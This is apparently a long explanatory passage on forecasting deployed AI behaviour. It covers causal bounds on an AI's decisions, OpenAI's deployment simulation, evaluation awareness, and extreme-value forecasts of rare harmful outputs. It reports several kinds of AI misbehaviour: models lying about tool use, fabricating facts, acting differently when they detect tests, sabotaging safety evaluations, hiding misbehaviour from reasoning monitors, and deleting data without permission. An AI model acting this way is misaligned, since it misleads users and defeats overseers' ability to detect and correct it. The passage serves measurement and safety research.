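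| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

The AI is grounded, so its world model contains the right frequencies. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. Which treatment will the AI choose?

Patients in states 1 and 4, who make up 40% of the total, already had a blood pressure of 1, so the results for them carry over. Treatment 1 works for all of them, and treatment 0 works for half, or 20% of all patients. The other 60% had never had a blood pressure of 1, and the AI's world model could predict any response from them. At one extreme, it predicts that treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none. Treatment 1's overall success rate minus treatment 0's is then 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. At the other extreme, it predicts that treatment 1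 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none. Treatment 0's overall success rate minus treatment 1's is then 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both numbers are negative, so each treatment is the worse one in some world model that fits everything the observer has seen, and the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues give two such models. Both models match every entry in the table, but with blood pressure set to 1, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20% in the first model, while treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80% in the second. The observations narrowed the range a little, since without them either gap could have been as low as −1.

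#### When the observer can rule something out

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any change that sets some variables to known values z. Suppose the AI also has some information c about the patient, such as age. For decision d, let q be the share of training cases that had the values z, p the share that had both z and c, and m the average utility in the latter. Let q\*, p\* and m\* be the same quantities for d\*. The AI will not choose d\* if

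m·p / (p + 1 − q) − (m\*·p\* + 1 − q\*) / (p\* + 1 − q\*) > 0.

The quantity 1 − q is the share of cases never seen with z. The formula gives the worst case, in which d would fail in all of them and d\* would succeed. With no extra information, p equals q and both denominators are 1, which gives the −0.4 and −0.8 above.

How common the new values already were in training matters most. If 80% of the training patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same success rates among them, the gap in favour of treatment 1 would have been at least 0.8 − (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.2, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0. With those success rates, any share above two thirds would have been enough to rule it out.

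Bellot and colleagues prove that the limit is exact for any pair of decisions. Whenever the inequality fails, they can construct a world model that fits the data and makes d\* at least as good as d. But with three or more options, comparing pairs can fail to rule out a decision that is never the best, because it might lose to one rival in some world models and to another in the rest.

Theorem 2 covers an AI that is grounded in several settings, in which experimenters have fixed some of the variables that will change. The observer uses the tightest limit from any of these settings, so adding a setting can narrow the range but never widen it. Suppose the change will set both blood pressure and heart rate to particular values. In ordinary training, 32% of patients had both of those values, and among them treatment 1 worked for 90% and treatment 0 for 30%. The gap in favour of treatment 1 could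 be as low as −0.49. Now suppose the AI also trained in a trial where a drug had fixed everyone's blood pressure at the required value. In that trial, 80% of patients had the heart rate that the change will fix, and the success rates among them were the same. The gap is now at least 0.72 − (0.24 + 0.2) = 0.28, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. An extra setting that fixed something irrelevant, such as the colour of the pills, wouldn't have helped.

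#### Changes that nobody can describe

A hospital often knows that its patients will differ from those in the training data, but not how. Theorem 3 concerns an AI that has been told only that the causes of some variable have changed. The observer then can't rule out any decision, whatever the data, because the gap between any two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1. The proof uses a new cause of blood pressure that gives each patient the value at which one treatment fails and the other works. Such a change is rare in practice, but an observer who has assumed nothing about the change can't exclude it.

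A little information about the new setting helps. Theorem 4 assumes that the observer and the AI both know how common each value of the AI's inputs will be there. Bellot and colleagues move the medical AI to an older population in which 90% of patients have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training, and ask what it will choose for those patients.

We can find the worst case for treatment 1 by counting. Out of 100 patients, 60 are in states 2, 3 and 5, which were never seen with this blood pressure. In the worst case, all 60 now have it, and treatment 0 would work for them but treatment 1 wouldn't. Ten patients must have a blood pressure of 0, and in the worst case they are all in state 1, where only treatment 1 works. Among the remaining 90, treatment 1 does better for 10 patients and worse for 60, which gives a gap of −50/90, or about −0.56 (the paper has −0.55). That is better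 than the −1 of Theorem 3, but it still rules nothing out. For treatment 0, the theorem gives −1, which is no improvement. Bellot and colleagues warn that their formula can give a looser bound than necessary, and it does here, since the same kind of count gives −80/90, or about −0.89.

This calculation assumes that only the causes of blood pressure have changed and that the five hidden states are as common among older patients as among younger ones. If they aren't, the limits don't hold.

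#### Imperfect knowledge and a different goal

A real AI's world model will contain errors. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by letting its probabilities differ from the true ones by up to a chosen distance. For the medical AI, with a distance of 0.1, they found limits of −0.55 and −0.88 by random sampling, instead of −0.4 and −0.8. If the distance applies to each treatment separately, the exact worst cases are slightly lower, at −0.6 and −0.9. They also allow for an AI that responds only to large differences in utility. The observer can then exclude a decision only if the gap exceeds some threshold λ.

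The AI may also have learned to pursue something other than the score the observer records. Suppose the medical AI maximises its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of the patients who recover as healthy, whichever treatment they had. The limits become 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. Bellot and colleagues think this suggests that behaviour could still be bounded when the AI's goal is only correlated with the intended one.

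This particular bound can never exclude a decision, however good the data, because it is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The assumption doesn't cover sick patients, so an AI that counted them all as healthy would satisfy it. The observer also needs to know that the AI's measure seldom counts failures as successes. In the version of the example where 80% of training patients had a blood pressure of 1, suppose the AI counts as healthy at most 10% of the patients who don't recover. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least 0.72 − (0.44 + 0.2) = 0.08, so the observer can again rule out treatment 0.

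Knowledge of causes narrows the range. If the observer knows that nothing hidden influences both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI's world model reflects this, the results for patients with a blood pressure of 1 apply to everyone. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half, so the gap is 0.5 and the AI is strongly predictable. This assumption would be false in Bellot and colleagues' example, because the hidden state affects both blood pressure and recovery. They show that a weaker assumption, that no such hidden influence remains after adjusting for another measured variable, also tightens the limits.

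#### Fairness and harm

Two further theorems concern how an AI's decisions look according to its own world model. By one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the expected utility would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Theorem 5 shows that an observer can learn almost nothing about this from the AI's behaviour. If patients in one group have an average utility of 0.7, belonging to the other group could have changed that average by anything from −0.7 to +0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never show that an AI is unfair in this sense, or that it is close to fair. Behaviour gives more useful bounds for some other definitions of fairness, which don't depend on what would have happened to the same person in another group.

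Theorem 6 concerns harm, meaning that a patient would have done better under a different decision. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so giving treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 harms between 0% and 40% of them. The table shows that the true figure is 20%, the patients in state 3. The paper's general formula gives the same range here, but it can't be right as printed, because it would imply that choosing one of two treatments that always work over the other harms everybody. The lower limit should be treatment 0's success rate minus treatment 1's, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit should be treatment 0's success rate or treatment 1's failure rate, whichever is smaller.

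### Where the assumptions may fail

These theorems rest on strong assumptions about the AI, including that it has a world model and always takes the decision that model rates highest. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) gives the best support for the first assumption. It proves that any agent able to generalise to goal-directed tasks with many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof doesn't establish the second assumption. The language models that changed their medical advice when a patient's tone became more colourful were not obviously maximising anything. Bellot and colleagues also mention AI systems trained never to take certain harmful actions, however useful, and an observer who treated such a system as a pure maximiser would predict the wrong choices.

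Grounding can fail even in settings where the AI was trained or tested, as it did for the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they were mistaken about their scorer.

The method's main attraction is that it allows for hidden causes of the outcome, like the five states. But the observer has to record everything the AI bases its decisions on and know which variables will change. If the AI responds to signs that it is being tested and the observer hasn't recorded those signs, behaviour in tests and in real use will look like behaviour in one setting. The AI also has to know about the change. An AI that sees a blood pressure of 1 but doesn't know about the second drug would treat the patient like any other with that reading and choose treatment 1, although the calculation above leaves both treatments possible. The causal model has no feedback loops, so it doesn't suit an assistant whose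 advice changes what patients later ask.

The method also requires outcomes to have a lowest and highest possible value. Failure rates do, but costs may not. Suppose the hospital pays an average of £3 per logged session to correct mistakes. If no session could cost more than £1,000, the average over all sessions is between £1.80 and £401.80. If a session in which a patient died could cost £1 million, the upper limit is more than £400,000, and assuming a larger lawsuit would raise it further. For rare disasters, the range depends mostly on the figure chosen for the worst outcome, which can't be learned from the logs.

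Finally, the theorems assume unlimited data in which the AI has tried every decision in every situation. A finished product usually makes the same choice whenever a situation recurs, so its logs may contain no results for the alternatives. Even if the logs do contain them, the observer has to widen the range for sampling error. If the 3% failure rate in the hospital's logs came from 1,000 sessions, the true rate could easily be 2% or 4%, which would change the lower limit from 1.8% to 1.2% or 2.4%.

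### Are wide bounds useless?

A director who asks how often the assistant fails and hears "between 1.8% and 41.8%" may feel that she has learned nothing. Manski reports that many scientists react the same way and prefer a single figure, even if it rests on fragile assumptions. He calls such figures "incredible certitude". In *Manski Acceptance speech Frontiers Award 18th edition* (2026), he argues that policies based on them maximise hypothetical rather than real welfare, and leave people unable to see the value of further research or of strategies for coping with uncertainty.

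Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. If the hospital has promised to withdraw the assistant if more than 1% of sessions fail, a lower limit of 1.8% means it must do so, with no assumption needed about the missing sessions. The same limit would also refute a simulation that predicted a failure rate of 1%. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) uses such limits to test computer models of real processes, and extends them to sequences of actions such as a course of treatment.

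Suppose instead that the alternative is a telephone line on which nurses fail 8% of callers. If unlogged sessions fail at most three times as often as logged ones, the assistant fails at most 5.4% of patients, so it is better than the telephone line at every failure rate in the range. Decision theorists call the telephone line "dominated" in this case, and almost all of them agree that one should discard dominated options. Without the assumption about unlogged sessions, neither option dominates, and Dominitz and Manski accept that no rule for choosing is best in every case. One reasonable rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, meaning how much worse the chosen option could turn out than the other. Keeping the assistant could make the failure rate up to 33.8 percentage points higher than with the nurses, while withdrawing it could make the rate at most 6.2 points higher than with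 the assistant. The nurses are therefore the better choice under this rule until someone finds out more.

The range also shows the director why more data would be useful, whereas a single estimate of 3% would give her no reason to collect any, because it is below the 5% at which she would withdraw the assistant. Suppose a nurse asks the patients who refused storage whether a doctor may review their session once and then delete it. Half of them agree, and 5% of their sessions are failures. The overall failure rate is then between 2.8% and 22.8%. If we also assume that at most 9% of the unreviewed sessions are failures, the upper limit falls to 4.6%, which is below the director's threshold.

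A harder objection to answer is that a worst-case range treats every possibility alike, however contrived. The limits for the medical AI include world models in which a treatment works for exactly the patients nobody has observed, like Goodman's emeralds that turn out blue after a certain date. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that covering every possibility may be a limitation, and point to work that gives each theory a probability instead. Manski knows of no serious foundation for thinking that simpler hypotheses are more often true, which weakens the case for favouring simpler world models. A forecaster who had watched fifty earlier AI systems move to new settings would have a better reason to expect some behaviours more than others, but her forecast would assume that the next system resembles those fifty, and the table of ranges would have to list that assumption too.

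## Forecasting how often a behaviour will occur

Forecasters rarely have fifty earlier AI systems to learn from, but a company that has released several versions of a model can look back at what people asked them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI replays old conversations up to one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the bad replies.

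The hospital could do the same if its developer offered it a new model. Staff would pick 5,000 of last month's messages at random and have the new model answer each one, given the conversation that led up to it. If doctors judged 40 of the replies dangerous, the hospital would forecast a rate of 0.8%. Nobody would have to measure patients' expertise or tone, because real messages already reflect these in the right proportions, along with causes that nobody has thought of. Hidden variables would therefore add little error to the forecast as long as next month's patients write like last month's.

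### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues follow five steps:

1. They sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
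4. They add any important new kinds to their list, fix a set of grading instructions for each kind, and have a language model apply them. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, they apply the same instructions to real conversations and compare the two rates.

They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about the results of a web search. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

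Only the last reply in each replayed conversation comes from the new model. If the old model had already annoyed the user, the new model has to answer an annoyed user, and the simulation doesn't show how that user would have responded to its reply. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but doing so didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

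Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The error is 2 if they forecast 10 cases per 100,000 replies and there are 20, or if they forecast 20 and there are 10. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the median error was 1.5. Across 60 combinations of model and behaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

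That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented facts that its own reasoning marked as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 replies, but supported extremism in fewer than 5. The previous model's rates would have predicted this broad ordering. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a log-scale correlation with the outcome of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

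Predicting changes in a rate is harder. OpenAI's usual tests use "challenging prompts", real conversations chosen because earlier models misbehaved in them. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's advantage is smaller, with 9 of 10 cases correct against 7 for the challenging prompts.

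The forecasts for GPT-5.4 included some clear successes and some bad failures. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

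In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for information. The forecast rate of this behaviour was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming that GPT-5.2's rate would continue would have given an estimate too low by a factor of only 3. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

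The simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues had predicted that it would beat this baseline. Their test gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two times in three. The test used a proper scoring rule that gives more weight to common behaviours, so the forecast for fabricated facts, which was wrong by a factor of 2.5, worsened the average score more than the forecast for calculator hacking did.

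Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer than the no-change baseline for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But the baseline was bound to be wrong by at least that much in those 11 categories, and nobody knows before release which rates will change. The hospital's staff would have to choose between a forecast of 0.8% and last month's rate without knowing whether the rate would change that much.

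### When OpenAI made the forecasts

Williams and colleagues publicly registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected one mistake in each of the two baselines, which made both stronger. The p-values below are for the hypothesis that the simulation is better.

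| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, after seeing the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

OpenAI therefore could not have used the forecasts behind the published GPT-5.4 accuracy figures when deciding whether to release the model. The forecasts it had in time were not significantly better than either baseline. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 figure doesn't count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the results. The results for the earlier models are retrospective.

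OpenAI also evaluated its own method. Its staff chose the categories, and its model GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader misses half the fabricated facts in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. Williams and colleagues had validated the graders in earlier work, but the conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

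### Errors from the simulation and errors from the messages

A forecast can fail because the simulated conditions differ from the live product or because people send different messages after the release. Suppose the hospital forecasts 0.8% dangerous replies and then observes 1.6%. Staff can replay the new model on its own conversations from after the release. If the replay gives 0.8% again, the change in messages made no difference, and the whole error comes from the simulation. Perhaps the web search returned different pages. If the replay gives 1.6%, the simulation was accurate and the messages had changed. In general,

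forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual),

where the first fraction on the right measures the effect of changed messages and the second measures the simulation's realism. As with groundwater models, the two errors can also cancel out.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation's lack of realism caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product's, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what people will type. But calculating how much error the simulation causes requires conversations with the new model, which exist only after its release. Before then, a developer can check the simulation only by replaying the old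 model on its own conversations, and the simulation may be less realistic for a new model that uses its tools differently.

Rates also drift while the same model stays in use. In the median category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, but in the categories with the most variation, the change of model made more difference. OpenAI also edited system prompts and adjusted other things during these periods, so changes in the messages may not explain all the drift. Williams and colleagues sampled messages from long periods and now think that the most recent ones might have worked better. The hospital may have to choose differently when it forecasts for January, because last January's messages could be a better guide to influenza season than November's.

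Simulating agents is harder because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing, and a developer can't safely run an unreleased model on live systems. For agents that write software, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 each simulated run alongside the real one and asked it to identify the real one. At first it picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when they also gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a collection of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Rates of misbehaviour were also similar in simulated and real runs, which is better evidence that the simulation is useful than GPT-5.4's inability to tell them apart. However, all of the roughly 120,000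 runs came from OpenAI employees, and customers may give agents different work.

### Public conversations

Outsiders can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

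Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so the sample offers few chances to see a model mishandle a long task.

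Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to rank 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. They warn that GPT-5.4 may have been "marking its own homework" when it graded other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model. A hospital choosing between developers could start with a ranking like this, but it would learn more by replaying its own patients' messages with each model.

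### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise when someone is testing it. For a forecaster, it is another variable that can differ between testing and deployment. If a model takes a share *a* of conversations for tests, then

overall rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

Suppose the hospital's assistant needlessly recommends antibiotics in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises every test case, the rate in testing will be 2%. If it mistakes 5% of real patients for test cases, the rate in deployment will be 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%. The staff can't correct for this by reweighting the test results, because the tests include no cases that the assistant believed were real.

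Existing tests are easy to tell from real use. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each as a test or real use. The copies recognised 98.9% to 100% of runs in every group of traditional tests. Exam-style questions and requests to write a file named solution.py gave many tests away. The copies also labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. The mislabelled real conversations came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

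A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently during it. The copies of GPT-5.2 recognised 99.9% of runs on a mathematics competition as tests, but the model that solved the problems never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how people will grade or monitor it.

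| | Real use | Simulation | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its developers. Almost all of the 26.8% comes from a single set of tasks about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%, compared with under 3% in most of the other fourteen sets. Evaluation awareness therefore depends heavily on the test, and a forecaster would have to measure it for each one. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it.

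The simulated conversations in this comparison were GPT-5.2's own, so the results don't show whether a new model would notice that an older one had written the earlier replies. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that release, partly answers this question. It reports very little metagaming when GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the release, continued conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.5.

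### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind with its new models. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that graders would flag 56 of every 100,000 replies as harassment, not accounting for the filters that block some bad replies. OpenAI called the method experimental and warned that its biases are sometimes significant. In July, it forecast 8.6 such replies per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

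Most of this apparent improvement must come from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment, because the July card predicts no significant difference between the two models in that category. OpenAI wrote that it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. So it never completed the fifth step for GPT-5.5, and without that step the forecasts are only estimates that nobody can check. It has promised to prioritise that comparison for future models.

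In the July card, OpenAI checked the simulation's realism by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and several of the latter errors were too large for chance to explain. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced no calculator hacking, but OpenAI had underestimated that behaviour by a factor of 21 for GPT-5.4, so this result is reassuring only if later improvements fixed the cause of that error. OpenAI also counts a change as significant if it would occur by chance less than 10% of the time, without correcting for the number of categories. Such a test could flag about two of 20 categories in which nothing had changed.

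OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Its monitoring of employees' use found increases similar in size to those it had forecast. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from employees, in which OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

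The same card reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, it would flag Astra half as often even if the two models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI's other tests also favour Astra, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a forecaster comparing two models needs to know that the monitor catches the same share of misbehaviour in both.

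### When a test finds no failures

Some behaviours are too rare to appear in a sample. If a failure has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. Seeing no failures in n trials therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If 300,000 trials produce no failures, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles a billion messages a day would fail 10,000 times a day. If none of the hospital's 1,000 test cases led to dangerous advice, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 dangerous replies in every 10,000.

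The rule assumes that the trials resemble future use and that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles. A developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it occurs less than once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

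Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times among about 700,000 real conversations. A behaviour that occurred in 3 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times on average and very rarely fewer than 10 times. They found no new kind, so they concluded that none occurred more often than 3 times in every 100,000 replies. The only evidence that the audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was relatively common.

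They also suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of patients' messages ask about children's doses. The hospital tests 5,000 of these and finds 10 dangerous replies, a rate of 0.2%. Questions about children's doses therefore contribute 0.2% × 1%, or 2 dangerous replies per 100,000 messages overall. A random sample of 10,000 messages would have included only about 100 of these questions and would probably have missed the problem. But if the staff also test 5,000 other messages and find no failures, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 59 dangerous replies to other messages per 100,000 messages overall. Heavier sampling gives a precise total only if the staff know that almost all dangerous replies are to questions about children's doses.

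### Forecasting from near misses

A single reply gives little information about a rare failure, because it shows only whether the failure happened that time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each message by estimating its elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it will show the behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, it will probably look safe to a tester who asks once, but the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%.

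A behaviour that is unlikely in any one reply can become likely over many. If each of the hospital's 10,000 monthly messages had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad reply would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 10% in a month and 70% in a year. In practice the probabilities vary greatly between messages, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. A deployment larger than the test will include messages with higher elicitation probabilities than any tested, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest probability in the deployment.

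They turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies under fairly general conditions that the top of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. Near the top, the logarithm of the share of messages scoring above ψ is then roughly a straight line in ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. If Q(n) is the probability that only one message in n exceeds, the line implies

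−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where the fitted line determines C and k.

Suppose the hospital tests 1,000 messages for replies that recommend a lethal dose. To keep the sums simple, the staff fit the curve to only two points, Q(100) and Q(1,000). They find that −log Q is 12 for n = 100 and 9 for n = 1,000, so it falls by a quarter for each tenfold increase in n.

| Number of messages | −log Q | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
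|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 0.0006% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.012% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.75 | 0.12% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 5.06 | 0.63% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 3.80 | 2.2% | Forecast |

The staff probably saw no bad reply in the test, but they can still forecast that the worst of 100,000 messages will have about a 1 in 160 (0.6%) chance of producing one. The forecast is sensitive to the top few scores. If the second measurement had been 9.5 instead of 9, the forecast would have been 0.26%, less than half as high.

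Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and calculated the probability that several Claude models would reply to each request with a particular harmful sentence. They then used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Among misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were that accurate.

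The average error in the first set of forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been very far off. A simpler method, which assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, had an average error of 2.4. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. An estimate that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

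The probability of one exact sentence is easy to calculate but is an unrealistic measure, since a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each request and counted those containing a key word. In three quarters of cases, they correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They also tested ordinary use, with 100,000 system prompts for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, and measured how often a model chose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and in those cases the method had only a small advantage, with an average error of 14 percentage points against 18 for the simpler method.

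Later researchers have built on this work. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used extreme value theory to forecast the worst risk among unseen requests. They split 7,725 harmful requests at random, forecast from 30% of them and checked the forecasts on the rest. They report that the forecasts worked, but the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first. The requests consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so most originals probably had versions in both groups. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that a line fitted to its highest risk scores gives better forecasts for rarer tasks. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate probabilities too small for deployment simulation to measure, but the method needs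 an explicit probability distribution over prompts, and its estimates apply to users only if their messages follow that distribution.

Nobody has checked such forecasts at the scale of a large product. Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond their test data. They think the method would extend to billions of messages, but going from 1,000 messages to a billion would mean extrapolating across six orders of magnitude.

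### New tools, attackers and situations outside the sample

Deployment simulation and extreme-value forecasts both assume that future messages will come from the same distribution as the sample. If the hospital gives its assistant access to laboratory results, last month's conversations will contain no patient asking it to explain a potassium reading and no case of the old assistant looking one up. Replaying a million of those conversations would not add any examples. Extending the line from the highest elicitation probabilities doesn't help either, because it describes rarer messages of the old kind. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method they tested would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

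Attackers who adapt create a different problem, because they seek out untested messages. Suppose one message in 100,000 would make the assistant give dangerous instructions. With 10,000 messages a month, the hospital should expect this about once every ten months. If an attacker finds such a message and posts it online, and 500 people send it the next day, that forecast will be far too low. The attackers in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't change their requests in response to the model's replies, but the growth of risk still depended on who was attacking. In one example, the highest elicitation probability was larger for requests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than for those written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it rose faster as the number of requests grew. A line fitted to one attacker's attempts is therefore unreliable for predicting the results of a more skilful attacker.

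The way developers collect samples leaves out other situations. OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT exclude business customers and attached files, so they don't cover conversations in which a hospital's patients send photographs of rashes. A sample of separate conversations also can't show what happens when many agents communicate with each other, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

Williams and colleagues recommend that developers keep writing test cases for new tools and hiring people to attack the model. This work may reveal that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because nobody knows how often real users will create the same conditions. A small supervised release like the one described earlier would give the hospital its first usable sample. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment. If it rose faster than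 the fitted line, the staff would have reason to stop the release before the first dangerous reply reached a patient.

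## Forecasting effects on users, firms and the economy

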